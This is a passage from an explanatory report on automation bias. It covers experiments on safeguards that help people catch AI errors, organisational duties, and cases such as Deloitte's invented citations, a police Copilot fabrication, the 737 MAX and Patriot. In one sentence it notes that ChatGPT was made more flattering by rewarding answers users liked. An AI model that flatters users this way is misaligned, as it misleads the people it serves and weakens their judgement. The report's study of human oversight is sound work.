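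In other experiments, explanations have helped specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy.

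Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists correct its errors, but their figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed about 30% of the diagnoses that came with reasoning and about 31% of those with little or none. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, at 80% against 75%, so some of the gain came from better advice. The reasoning still showed an advantage in a statistical model that allowed for this, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. More clearly, listing alternative diagnoses did little to make radiologists doubt the first one, as they followed 80% of the wrong diagnoses at the top of a list with faulty reasons.

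Explanations that help on average do not help every user. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four of them improved, but 20 got worse.

Differences in the effort of checking may account for much of this disagreement. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In one task, finding a way through a maze, a person can quickly see whether a proposed route runs into a wall. But checking whether a mole is suspiciously asymmetrical takes the same expertise as diagnosing it. An explanation is a safeguard only for users who can easily test it, and for everyone else it does more to persuade than to help them catch errors.

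### Source links

A link to the source makes an answer easier to check without making it more persuasive. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues that compared explanations with clickable sources. Explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources helped people rely on right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues also count source citations among the features with more reliable effects.

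People may not read the sources, however. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, note that Kim's participants clicked on at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. Kim's team had also made sure that the linked pages were accurate and of high quality, so participants may have been reacting to a reputable name. A real tool can cite a respectable source that doesn't support the claim, or invent a source, and a user who never clicks won't notice.

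Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Each of their 208 participants judged eight claims using the verdict, the AI's stated certainty and two documents they could open with a click. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when the screen also showed an explanation from the AI, and participants with more trust in the AI tended to use its explanations. A designer who adds a fluent explanation may therefore draw users' attention away from the documents, which are the better safeguard.

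A feature that people find useful doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. By following the link from each sentence of a summary, a caseworker can discover that the AI tool invented or distorted something, but not that it left out an arrest, because an omitted sentence has no link. To find omissions, she needs the marks suggested earlier for pages the summary doesn't cover.

### Uncertainty highlighting and implied answers

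Highlighting is meant to draw the user's attention to the doubtful parts of an answer. A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word it generates, and software can colour the less probable ones. Bo and colleagues tested this in the 400-participant experiment described earlier by marking very uncertain words in red and slightly uncertain ones in pink. For another group, GPT-4o only implied the answer. On the logic questions it argued for an option without naming it, and on the bean-counting questions it left out the last step of the calculation. The remaining participants saw either plain advice or advice with a reminder to verify it.

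The table shows how often participants followed advice on the logic questions when it differed from their own first answer. The last column gives the ratio explained earlier, which is higher when people are better at telling good advice from bad.

| Version | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
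| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three safeguards reduced overreliance. Participants who saw highlighting or an implied answer also followed less of the good advice, but those declines were small enough to be due to chance. Only the reminder improved the ratio significantly, and only just (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues found no other significant improvement in twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, so this one could also be due to chance. Each version had only about 100 participants answering two questions of each kind, so the experiment could also have missed modest benefits.

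The bean-counting questions show more clearly how a safeguard can lower trust in good and bad advice alike. With plain advice, participants moved at least slightly towards 91% of the good estimates and 85% of the bad ones. When the answer was only implied, the figures were 67% and 57%. Many participants apparently decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the trouble.

Highlighting may not mark the doubtful claims, because a model can be uncertain about wording, such as "large" or "big", but not about the fact, or it can give a false date with high confidence. Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how the software chose which words to colour. On the logic questions, participants who saw the highlighting gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting advice than after choosing correctly. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting reduced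 overreliance in information search, where users can look up a doubtful detail. Highlighting would not help with the missing arrest, because it marks only words that appear in the text.

### Rating each answer

Another approach is to rate the whole answer. Qazi and colleagues had earlier found that trained physicians scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. They tested a rating in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, released in June 2026. They randomly divided 72 physicians with training in AI into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

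One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Under the trial plan that Qazi and colleagues registered, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each produce a confidence score for the recommendation. The light would be red if the average score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

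Reviewers scored the answers in much the same way as in the earlier trial. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some of the best evidence for any safeguard, because the participants were professionals and the trial measured the quality of their work. But the interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

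The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with sound and flawed advice. If the ratings made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain on the flawed cases was about 15 points. If the ratings also led physicians to doubt sound advice, the gain on the flawed cases was larger. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the statement about ChatGPT's general accuracy. That statement is the same for every case, so it can't show a physician which recommendation to doubt.

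### When the rating is wrong

A rating is itself an AI output, and users can rely on it too much. The trial may have been an easy test for the raters, because ChatGPT had not made the mistakes they were judging. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating errors made by the same model or a closely related one. If both have learned the same mistaken association between a symptom and a disease, GPT-5.1 is likely to approve the wrong diagnosis. The other two models may approve it too, since developers train their models on much of the same text. Averaging the three ratings only helps when the models make different mistakes.

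How much this matters depends on what users do when there is no red light. Suppose that physicians catch 40% of a tool's errors without ratings. With ratings, they catch 70% of the errors marked red but relax about the rest and catch only 10% of those. If the raters mark a share s of the errors red, the share that physicians catch is:

0.7s + 0.1(1 − s)

In this invented example, physicians catch 58% of errors if the raters mark 80% of them, but only 28% if the raters mark 30%. The ratings make physicians safer here only if the raters mark more than half of the errors. A designer therefore has to test the raters on mistakes the tool actually makes, and watch how users treat an answer that the raters wrongly approved.

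The trial plan included two precautions against complacency. A green light required complete confidence from all three models, and the usual safety warnings stayed on the screen even when the light was green. Such caution can also lead physicians to reject good advice, because a correct recommendation for an unusual case can easily fall below ChatGPT's average and be marked red. If this happens often enough, they will learn to ignore red lights. *Who Does What?* lists alert fatigue among physicians as one of the risks of safeguards that interrupt people.

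### Why users' preferences are a poor guide

Effective safeguards are often unpopular. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful than the questions about assumptions, which worked better. All three safeguards that Bo and colleagues tested made people rate ChatGPT's advice as less helpful. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, people enjoyed searching with a language model more than with ordinary search, even when they made less accurate decisions with it.

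A designer who chooses safeguards by asking users what they prefer will therefore tend to choose weak ones, much as OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering by rewarding answers that users liked. This strengthens the case for making designers responsible for safeguards, because users who never learn of the errors they missed have no reason to ask for better protection. It is also a reason not to let users switch off a safeguard that protects someone else, such as an asylum applicant.

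Annoyance still matters because users who resent a forced step can click through it without thinking, which makes the tool slower to use but no safer. Bo and colleagues found that implied answers nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice for the bean-counting questions, relative to the time they had spent on their own first answer. Highlighting also slowed them down. The reminder added little time and worked at least as well, so making people spend longer on advice does not by itself make them better at judging it.

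### Which safeguards improve judgement

The safeguards that seem most likely to help users tell good advice from bad either give them information about the particular answer or make that answer easy to check. Source links, evidence on the same screen and explanations that users can easily test all do this. So do case-specific ratings, as long as the raters can recognise the tool's real errors. Fluent explanations mostly raise trust in everything the tool produces, at least among people who lack the expertise to question them. Hiding the answer mostly lowers trust in everything, and so far highlighting improbable words has done little better. Asking users to answer first protects them when the AI is wrong, but in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment such forcing harmed them about as much when the AI was right.

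Lowering trust overall can still be worthwhile. If a missed error could put someone in detention and a needless check takes ten minutes, a ministry should accept many needless checks. But if a safeguard only makes caseworkers more suspicious, they still don't know where to look, so they have to spread their checking over every case.

Checking only the outputs that a rating marks red can save a lot of time. In the earlier example, a user who checked every output of a tool with a 2% error rate spent 625 minutes for each error she caught. Suppose a rating marks 80% of the wrong outputs red and 10% of the right ones. Among 1,000 outputs, it marks 16 of the 20 wrong ones and 98 of the 980 right ones. If she checks only those 114, at ten minutes each, and again spots 80% of the errors she looks at, she spends about 89 minutes per error caught. However, she catches about 13 errors instead of 16,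 because she doesn't check the four wrong outputs that the rating missed.

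## What the deploying organisation controls

The deploying organisation decides how much time a user has to check the tool's outputs, and therefore whether she can check 114 of them or all 1,000. It also decides whether to use the tool for this task, which tool to buy, what to reward, who may overrule the tool, and what happens after someone finds an error. Only the deploying organisation can make these decisions, although designers can advise on them and users can complain about them.

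### From buying the tool to logging its errors

The most important choice is which tasks the tool is used for, because a tool that is safe for one task can be dangerous for another. An organisation that buys a tool for summarising asylum interviews chooses the task once and can test the tool beforehand. If an organisation instead gives its staff a general-purpose assistant, such as Microsoft's Copilot, each employee makes that choice many times a day unless the organisation sets limits.

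An organisation can often change how a tool works after choosing it. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a New York hospital group's pilot of a tool that drafts the account of a patient's stay. The group's own team spent weeks working out what a good account contains, then wrote the prompt. In the pilot, which covered 100 admissions, junior doctors edited the AI's drafts less than drafts written by physicians, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI's. Judged only by the amount of editing, the AI's drafts would have seemed better.

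NYU Langone responded by linking every fact in a summary to the clinical note it came from. These links can help readers find inaccuracies, though not omissions. That suited the pilot, because the senior doctors had rated the AI's drafts as more complete but less accurate than the physicians'.

Workload and rewards determine whether staff use such links. Kahn and colleagues note that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, as the US Army and Navy did with the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems. They expect worse outcomes where an organisation's procedures don't match its goals. A ministry has this problem if it wants accurate decisions but ranks caseworkers by the number of claims they close.

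Staff also need to know that they may overrule the tool. The ICO's *Task 5*, guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, warns that people may defer to a system because they fear being held liable for disagreeing with it. An employer adds to this fear if it demands a written reason only when someone rejects the tool's advice. It could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether the user accepted or rejected the advice.

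Organisations can also log the errors that users correct and report them to the product maker, which can then fix them for everyone rather than for one person. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this happens. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Some of these companies may keep thorough internal logs, but product makers can't learn from errors that their customers don't report.

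### A checking rule that nobody can follow

The following example is illustrative. A worker receives 60 AI outputs a day, and each takes four minutes to verify. Her employer requires her to verify all of them and allows 90 minutes a day for it. The number she can verify is:

time allowed ÷ time per check = 90 ÷ 4 = 22.5

Checking all 60 would take four hours, so she can finish at most 22 in the time allowed. The rule also requires her to verify the other 38, but nobody could do that in time. It would be unfair to blame her for missing an error in one of them.

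A rule that workers must check every AI output does more harm if they also have to sign for each check. If a worker has 60 outputs to check in a day but time to check only 22 properly, the records will still show 60 checks. Her manager sees full compliance and has no reason to change the workload. If an unchecked output later harms someone, her signature becomes evidence against her.

The rule also makes the tool appear to save more time than it does. Suppose the tool saves six minutes on each output, or 360 minutes a day. The employer appears to gain 270 minutes after subtracting the 90 minutes for checking. If the worker checked everything, the gain would be only 120 minutes, so more than half of the apparent saving comes from leaving 38 outputs unchecked. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about criminal justice, where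 checking every significant claim uses up some of the time that AI saves but may be necessary.

The employer could make it possible to check every output by allowing four hours for checking, giving the worker only 22 outputs a day, or buying a tool whose source links cut each check to a minute and a half. It could also tell her which outputs to check instead of requiring her to check them all. Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, she spots 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks, and a rating marks outputs red as accurately as in the earlier example. If she checks 22 outputs at random, she catches about 29% of the errors. If she checks the seven or so marked red and then 15 others, she catches more than two-thirds. Some errors still get through, but the employer has openly accepted that risk instead of passing it on to her.

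### Green's case against oversight policies

Governments have adopted similar rules for their own algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies, including laws, proposed laws and guidance documents, on how officials should oversee algorithms. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI systems. Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green criticises oversight of individual cases, where an official judges each output as the algorithm produces it.

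Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. A policy that relies on an ineffective check makes a faulty algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to defend or reject. When the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to the junior official who made the final decision.

In the experiments described earlier, people caught some kinds of error well, which supports a more moderate version of the first claim. But Green's conclusion about false security still holds, because an agency can't know whether its officials' oversight makes the tool safe enough unless it knows how often they catch errors.

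Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would still allow government algorithms and human oversight of them. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that any planned human oversight works. The agency would have to publish this justification and get approval after public review. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with human oversight. Under this system, the Home Office would probably have to run the experiment with faulty summaries described earlier, and publish the results, before using the tool on live claims.

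The ICO recommends training staff to oversee algorithms by teaching them how machine learning works, where it fails, and how to avoid trusting it too much or too little. But a 20-hour course did not make the physicians in Qazi's trial reliable at catching errors, so an agency that relies on training should have to show that its own course works, as Green asks.

Another objection to Green is that gathering evidence takes time, during which people suffer from the errors of the existing process. The students in Skitka's experiment, for example, did better overall with a fallible aid than without one, so a rule that delays such an aid does harm. Green's restriction to high-stakes decisions limits this harm but does not remove it, since unaided officials make high-stakes mistakes too.

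Public approval could itself create the false security that Green criticises. A city council that lacks the expertise to question a vendor's evidence may approve a bad tool, and the agency can then cite the council's vote as well as the official's signature in its defence. Approval also covers only tools that an agency formally adopts for a particular purpose. In two well-documented failures in 2025, staff caused errors by using general-purpose AI for small jobs that no such review would have covered.

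### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which applies to people who must meet obligations to receive benefits. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, cited two books and an article that do not exist, and gave a real article the wrong title. Paoli (2025) reports that it also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic noticed the errors, and in August a journalist asked the department about them.

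Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released. The employment department had assessed a proposal that set out the risks, then agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI assistant, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Completing citations this way is riskier than ordinary clerical work because a language model may invent the missing details.

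The whole team's training had stressed checking AI output against the sources. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. As with lawyers' citations, each reference was easy to check, so it was fair to give the staff that duty, and they did not fulfil it. But the firm also had a duty to make sure that someone checked before the report went out.

In an October 2025 letter about the errors, Deloitte's Australian chief executive apologised and accepted responsibility on the firm's behalf for not following appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025). Six weeks earlier, Deloitte had told the finance department that its staff reviewed the output in line with their training and the firm's policies.

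Deloitte also refunded the final instalment of its fee. In correspondence released under freedom-of-information law, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) had demanded A$97,587, about 22% of the contract's original value. The department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, which contradicted Deloitte's account. It added that the firm had admitted breaking its internal policy on telling clients about AI use.

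Region reported that a corrected version, with more than a dozen of the errors removed, appeared on the department's website on 3 October. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. It also added a description of its AI use to the report's methodology. As Deloitte described it, the addition covers the code analysis, which the department had approved, but not the work on citations that caused the errors.

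### A football match that never took place

In November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without away supporters. The city's safety advisory group had decided on 16 October that the visiting fans should not attend, which was what West Midlands Police wanted. For another meeting on 24 October, the police gave the group a written report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United, but that match never took place and the claim came from the AI tool Copilot.

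The force's then chief constable traced the error in a letter to MPs on the Home Affairs Committee (Guildford, 2026). On 5 September an intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in Britain, and emailed the result to the commander planning the operation, who included the match in the plan. The intelligence manager also mentioned the match at a senior officers' meeting on 17 September. Five weeks later it appeared in the report to the safety group.

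Anyone who handled the claim could have looked up West Ham's past matches in about a minute. But officers who read it in an email or a plan may not have known that it came from an AI tool, so a warning about AI would not have helped them. The force could have dealt with this by requiring staff to record where each claim came from and who had checked it.

The force had a procedure for validating intelligence, but *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) found that some of the material in the report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure. The force was also slow to train staff in using Copilot. According to minutes obtained by the JC, a Jewish newspaper, a senior officer told an ethics panel on 17 September, the day of the senior officers' meeting, that the force had written a policy on Copilot but was still analysing training needs. The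 officer also told the panel that training all officers would probably be very expensive.

The imaginary match did not cause the original decision, because the police told the safety group about it only afterwards. Cooke listed it among eight inaccuracies in the report, most of which concerned disorder around a Maccabi Tel Aviv match in Amsterdam in 2024. He concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, had influenced the force's assessment. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds that some of the false claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, and that a letter to the group's chair six days before the decision contained some AI-generated information. The tool's errors may therefore have contributed to the ban, but officers who already regarded the fans as dangerous had less reason to question its output.

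Guildford twice told MPs that AI was not the source of the West Ham claim. He corrected this in January 2026 and retired the same month under pressure to resign. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised him for not finding out the facts. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told him about it.

In August the police watchdog IOPC (2026) announced it was investigating Guildford, another senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two more senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure the report received enough scrutiny. The IOPC had not decided whether any of them had a case to answer.

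Both the chief constable and the person who used the tool came under scrutiny, so this is not a simple case of a moral crumple zone. But the IOPC investigates only the police, so its choice of whom to investigate does not show how much Microsoft's design contributed to the error.

Guildford's temporary successor suspended the use of Copilot and promised tailored training, The JC reported. The suspension was still in force in March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). Police Professional reported that in August the head of Police.AI, a centre that develops AI tools for police forces, told forces across England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements. Suspending Copilot prevents false claims generated by Copilot, but an unchecked claim from a website could still reach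 a report by the same route.

### The shared responsibility model

Organisations could try to prevent such failures by writing down exactly who must do what. Cloud computing companies already do this with their customers through a "shared responsibility model". Typically, the provider secures the data centres and the customer controls who can log in to its accounts. In an article for ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, ShanShan Pa applies the model to AI by comparing the parties to those who make, supply and drive a car.

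| Party | Comparison | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Car manufacturer | Test and secure the model; set terms of use |
| AI platform | Dealership or rental company | Monitor use, filter content and keep logs |
| Customer or end user | Driver | Control what goes into the system; verify what comes out |

Such a table is useful because it separates the company that trains a model from the one that builds a product with it, and shows buyers that neither will check each answer for them. Before signing a contract, an organisation can also use it to find tasks that nobody has taken on, such as reporting errors to the designer. But it would have done little to help Deloitte, whose staff already knew they had to check AI output against the sources.

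The table's last row treats the customer and the end user as one party, although in most workplaces the customer is the employer and the end user is an employee. Pa writes that drivers who speed are responsible for the accidents they cause. But drivers usually choose their own speed, and a worker who has 90 minutes to verify 60 outputs has no such choice. Her employer can accept the duty to verify outputs when it signs the contract, then pass that duty to her without giving her enough time to do it.

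Splitting the row in two would correct this, but the duties would still affect one another, because one party's conduct often changes how carefully another pays attention when using AI tools. For instance, a designer who adds fluent explanations to make a tool more transparent may lead inexperienced users to accept more of its wrong answers. In cloud computing, by contrast, a customer's weak password does not weaken the locks on the data centre.

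The number of errors that get past the worker depends on all three parties:

errors made × (1 − share of outputs checked × share of errors spotted)

Suppose, with invented figures, that three of her 60 daily outputs are wrong, she checks 22 at random, and she spots 80% of the errors in those. About 2.1 errors a day get through. The designer then improves the tool so that two outputs a day are wrong, which should reduce the figure to 1.4. But her manager sees that errors are rarer and halves her checking time, so she checks 11 outputs. Because she now rarely finds an error, her attention slips and she spots only half the errors in those. About 1.8 errors a day get through, so more than half of the expected improvement is lost. Yet everyone would appear in a table of duties as having done their part, because the designer improved the tool, the employer provided time for checking and the worker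 used all of it.

A better agreement would state what each party needs from the others to do its part. The worker might agree to verify 22 outputs a day if the employer allows four minutes for each and tells her which ones to check, and if the product maker supplies links to the sources. The employer would also test the arrangement regularly by planting known errors among outputs that affect nobody, counting how many go unnoticed, and reporting the results to the product maker. The employer should run this test because it can observe the tool, the workload and the users together.

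## Accountability in aviation, air defence and automated driving

Airlines already test pilots this way, by giving them faults to deal with in a simulator, where nobody is in danger, and seeing how they respond. Aviation, air defence and, more recently, driving all rely on people to supervise automated machines, and in each field people have died because a supervisor did not correct a machine in time. Investigators and courts have recorded in detail who had control in these accidents, who was blamed, who paid and what changed afterwards.

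### How aviation divides responsibility

Before a manufacturer can sell an airliner in the United States, it has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets the safety rules. The airline then has to maintain the aircraft, set operating procedures and train its crews, who must qualify on each type of aircraft they fly and return to the simulator regularly. The crew has to fly safely with the aircraft and training it has been given.

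As part of certification, the manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and rates how serious each failure would be. The more serious the rating, the rarer the failure has to be. But the rating depends partly on what the manufacturer expects the crew to do, because a fault that pilots correct within seconds may be harmless, while the same fault can destroy the aircraft if they don't. The rate of accidents from a fault is:

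fault rate × share of crews who do not correct it in time

FAA guidance accepts a catastrophic failure only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and is catastrophic unless the crew corrects it. To meet the standard, no more than about one crew in 10,000 could fail to correct it. If one crew in 100 fails, accidents are a hundred times more frequent than the guidance accepts. A manufacturer that assumes every crew will respond promptly is treating the crew failure rate as zero without having measured it.

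International rules also keep aviation accident investigation separate from blame and liability, and its only purpose is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It told a Senate committee that it does not regulate or certify anyone and tries to improve safety through recommendations. Federal law keeps its reports, including their factual sections, out of civil lawsuits, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), a summary of a court order. Witnesses who know this have less reason to hide their mistakes. Victims can still sue and prosecutors can still bring charges, but they have to assemble their own evidence.

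### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an older airliner, with larger engines that tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

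In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a false reading, which triggered MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. All 189 people on board died. Five months later a false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

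NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains how the design passed certification. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", the second-lowest of four levels, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately. The assumption followed FAA guidance, and the FAA accepted it. Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but reproduced only the movement that MCAS would cause. The crews in the accidents faced several symptoms at once, because the sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake, as a warning of a stall, and brought up alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

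The pilots arguably should have coped. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. Their captain used two switches to cut electric power to the system MCAS controlled, and flew to the destination by adjusting the aircraft by hand. At a congressional hearing in 2019, the Republican Sam Graves said pilots trained in the United States would have handled the emergency.

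But even the successful captain turned the power back on, saw the problem return and had to turn it off again. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the switches, but by then the aircraft was so badly out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. They then apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. A design that is safe only when the crew does as well as the best of these three is dangerous.

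Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The NTSB said that its recommendations responded to assumptions made in certification and were not a judgement of the crews (Shepardson, 2019).

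Prosecutors charged one individual, a former Boeing chief technical pilot accused of misleading the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing itself agreed in 2021 to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, with most of the money going to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking that agreement. The U.S. District Court recounts that a judge rejected a plea deal in December 2024 as contrary to the public interest.

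The government then made a new agreement with Boeing and asked the court to drop the case. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and its own safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant. According to FlightGlobal, the judge dismissed the case in November 2025 but wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. Some families challenged the outcome, and the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against them in March 2026.

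The engineering changes were more decisive than the punishment, and the response did not rely on telling pilots to be more alert. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare readings from both sensors. Shepardson reported that the system would not operate if the readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and could normally operate only once. The FAA required 737 MAX pilots to train in a simulator before the aircraft returned to service. The NTSB made seven recommendations and called for better methods of checking what manufacturers assume about pilots.

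### Who has the last word in the cockpit

Kahn and colleagues compare how Airbus and Boeing divide control between pilot and machine. Airbus uses hard limits, which block commands that would break up the aircraft or make it uncontrollable. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn pilots but let them override the limit. Airbus therefore relies more on its designers to foresee dangerous situations, and Boeing more on the pilot's judgement in the moment.

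Neither approach removes the risk. In 2009 ice on an Air France Airbus caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and failed to recognise it amid a flurry of alerts. They rarely had to deal with stalls because automation normally prevents them. Everyone on board died. Critics asked whether Airbus's protections had left pilots too dependent on them.

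MCAS caused a different problem because it did not behave as Boeing pilots expected. They had learned to fly an aircraft that gave them final control, and Boeing had not properly told them about software that would repeatedly counteract their inputs. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this broke Boeing's own principle of designing around pilots' past training and experience.

They conclude that either philosophy can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it. The evidence for this is mostly that both companies' aircraft are popular and very safe, but that also reflects good airlines, training and air traffic control. Still, the 737 MAX shows why users need to know what a tool will do when they disagree with it, because a user who wrongly believes she can overrule it will waste time trying.

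### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis can both track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. They offer similar degrees of automation. Operators can identify and engage every target themselves, approve targets the system has picked out, or let the system fire unless somebody stops it.

The two services used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics of the Army's training said it taught rote drills at the expense of judgement. The Navy had several sailors help identify each contact, even when the system was in an autonomous mode. It also warned them in training material that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft could be faulty.

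During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In a third friendly-fire incident, a coalition aircraft attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target. The operators were formally able to refuse, but they had learned from guidance, training and Patriot's earlier success to react quickly and trust the system.

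Patriot's error rate may not have looked alarming beforehand. According to a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. The two aircraft lost amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a system that rarely misidentifies aircraft will eventually kill someone on its own side, and an operator who trusts every alarm can't prevent it.

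The board attributed the losses to a series of human and machine failures. It said Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were badly matched to the mission, and called for more operator control, supported by new displays and training. These findings placed much of the responsibility on the Army and the system's design, and less on the soldiers operating it. However, American law generally stops a service member's family from suing the government for compensation over a death in service.

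The Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent the crew of the USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The Navy punished none of the crew. Its investigators recommended improving the displays, which did not make it obvious whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability.

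These incidents show how much an organisation's choice of default mode and training can affect whether operators question the machine, even though an Army operator and a Navy operator could have almost the same controls. The incidents happened in different wars, 15 years apart, so they can't show which service had the safer policy.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone.

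Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, which left Vasquez to watch a mostly reliable system alone.

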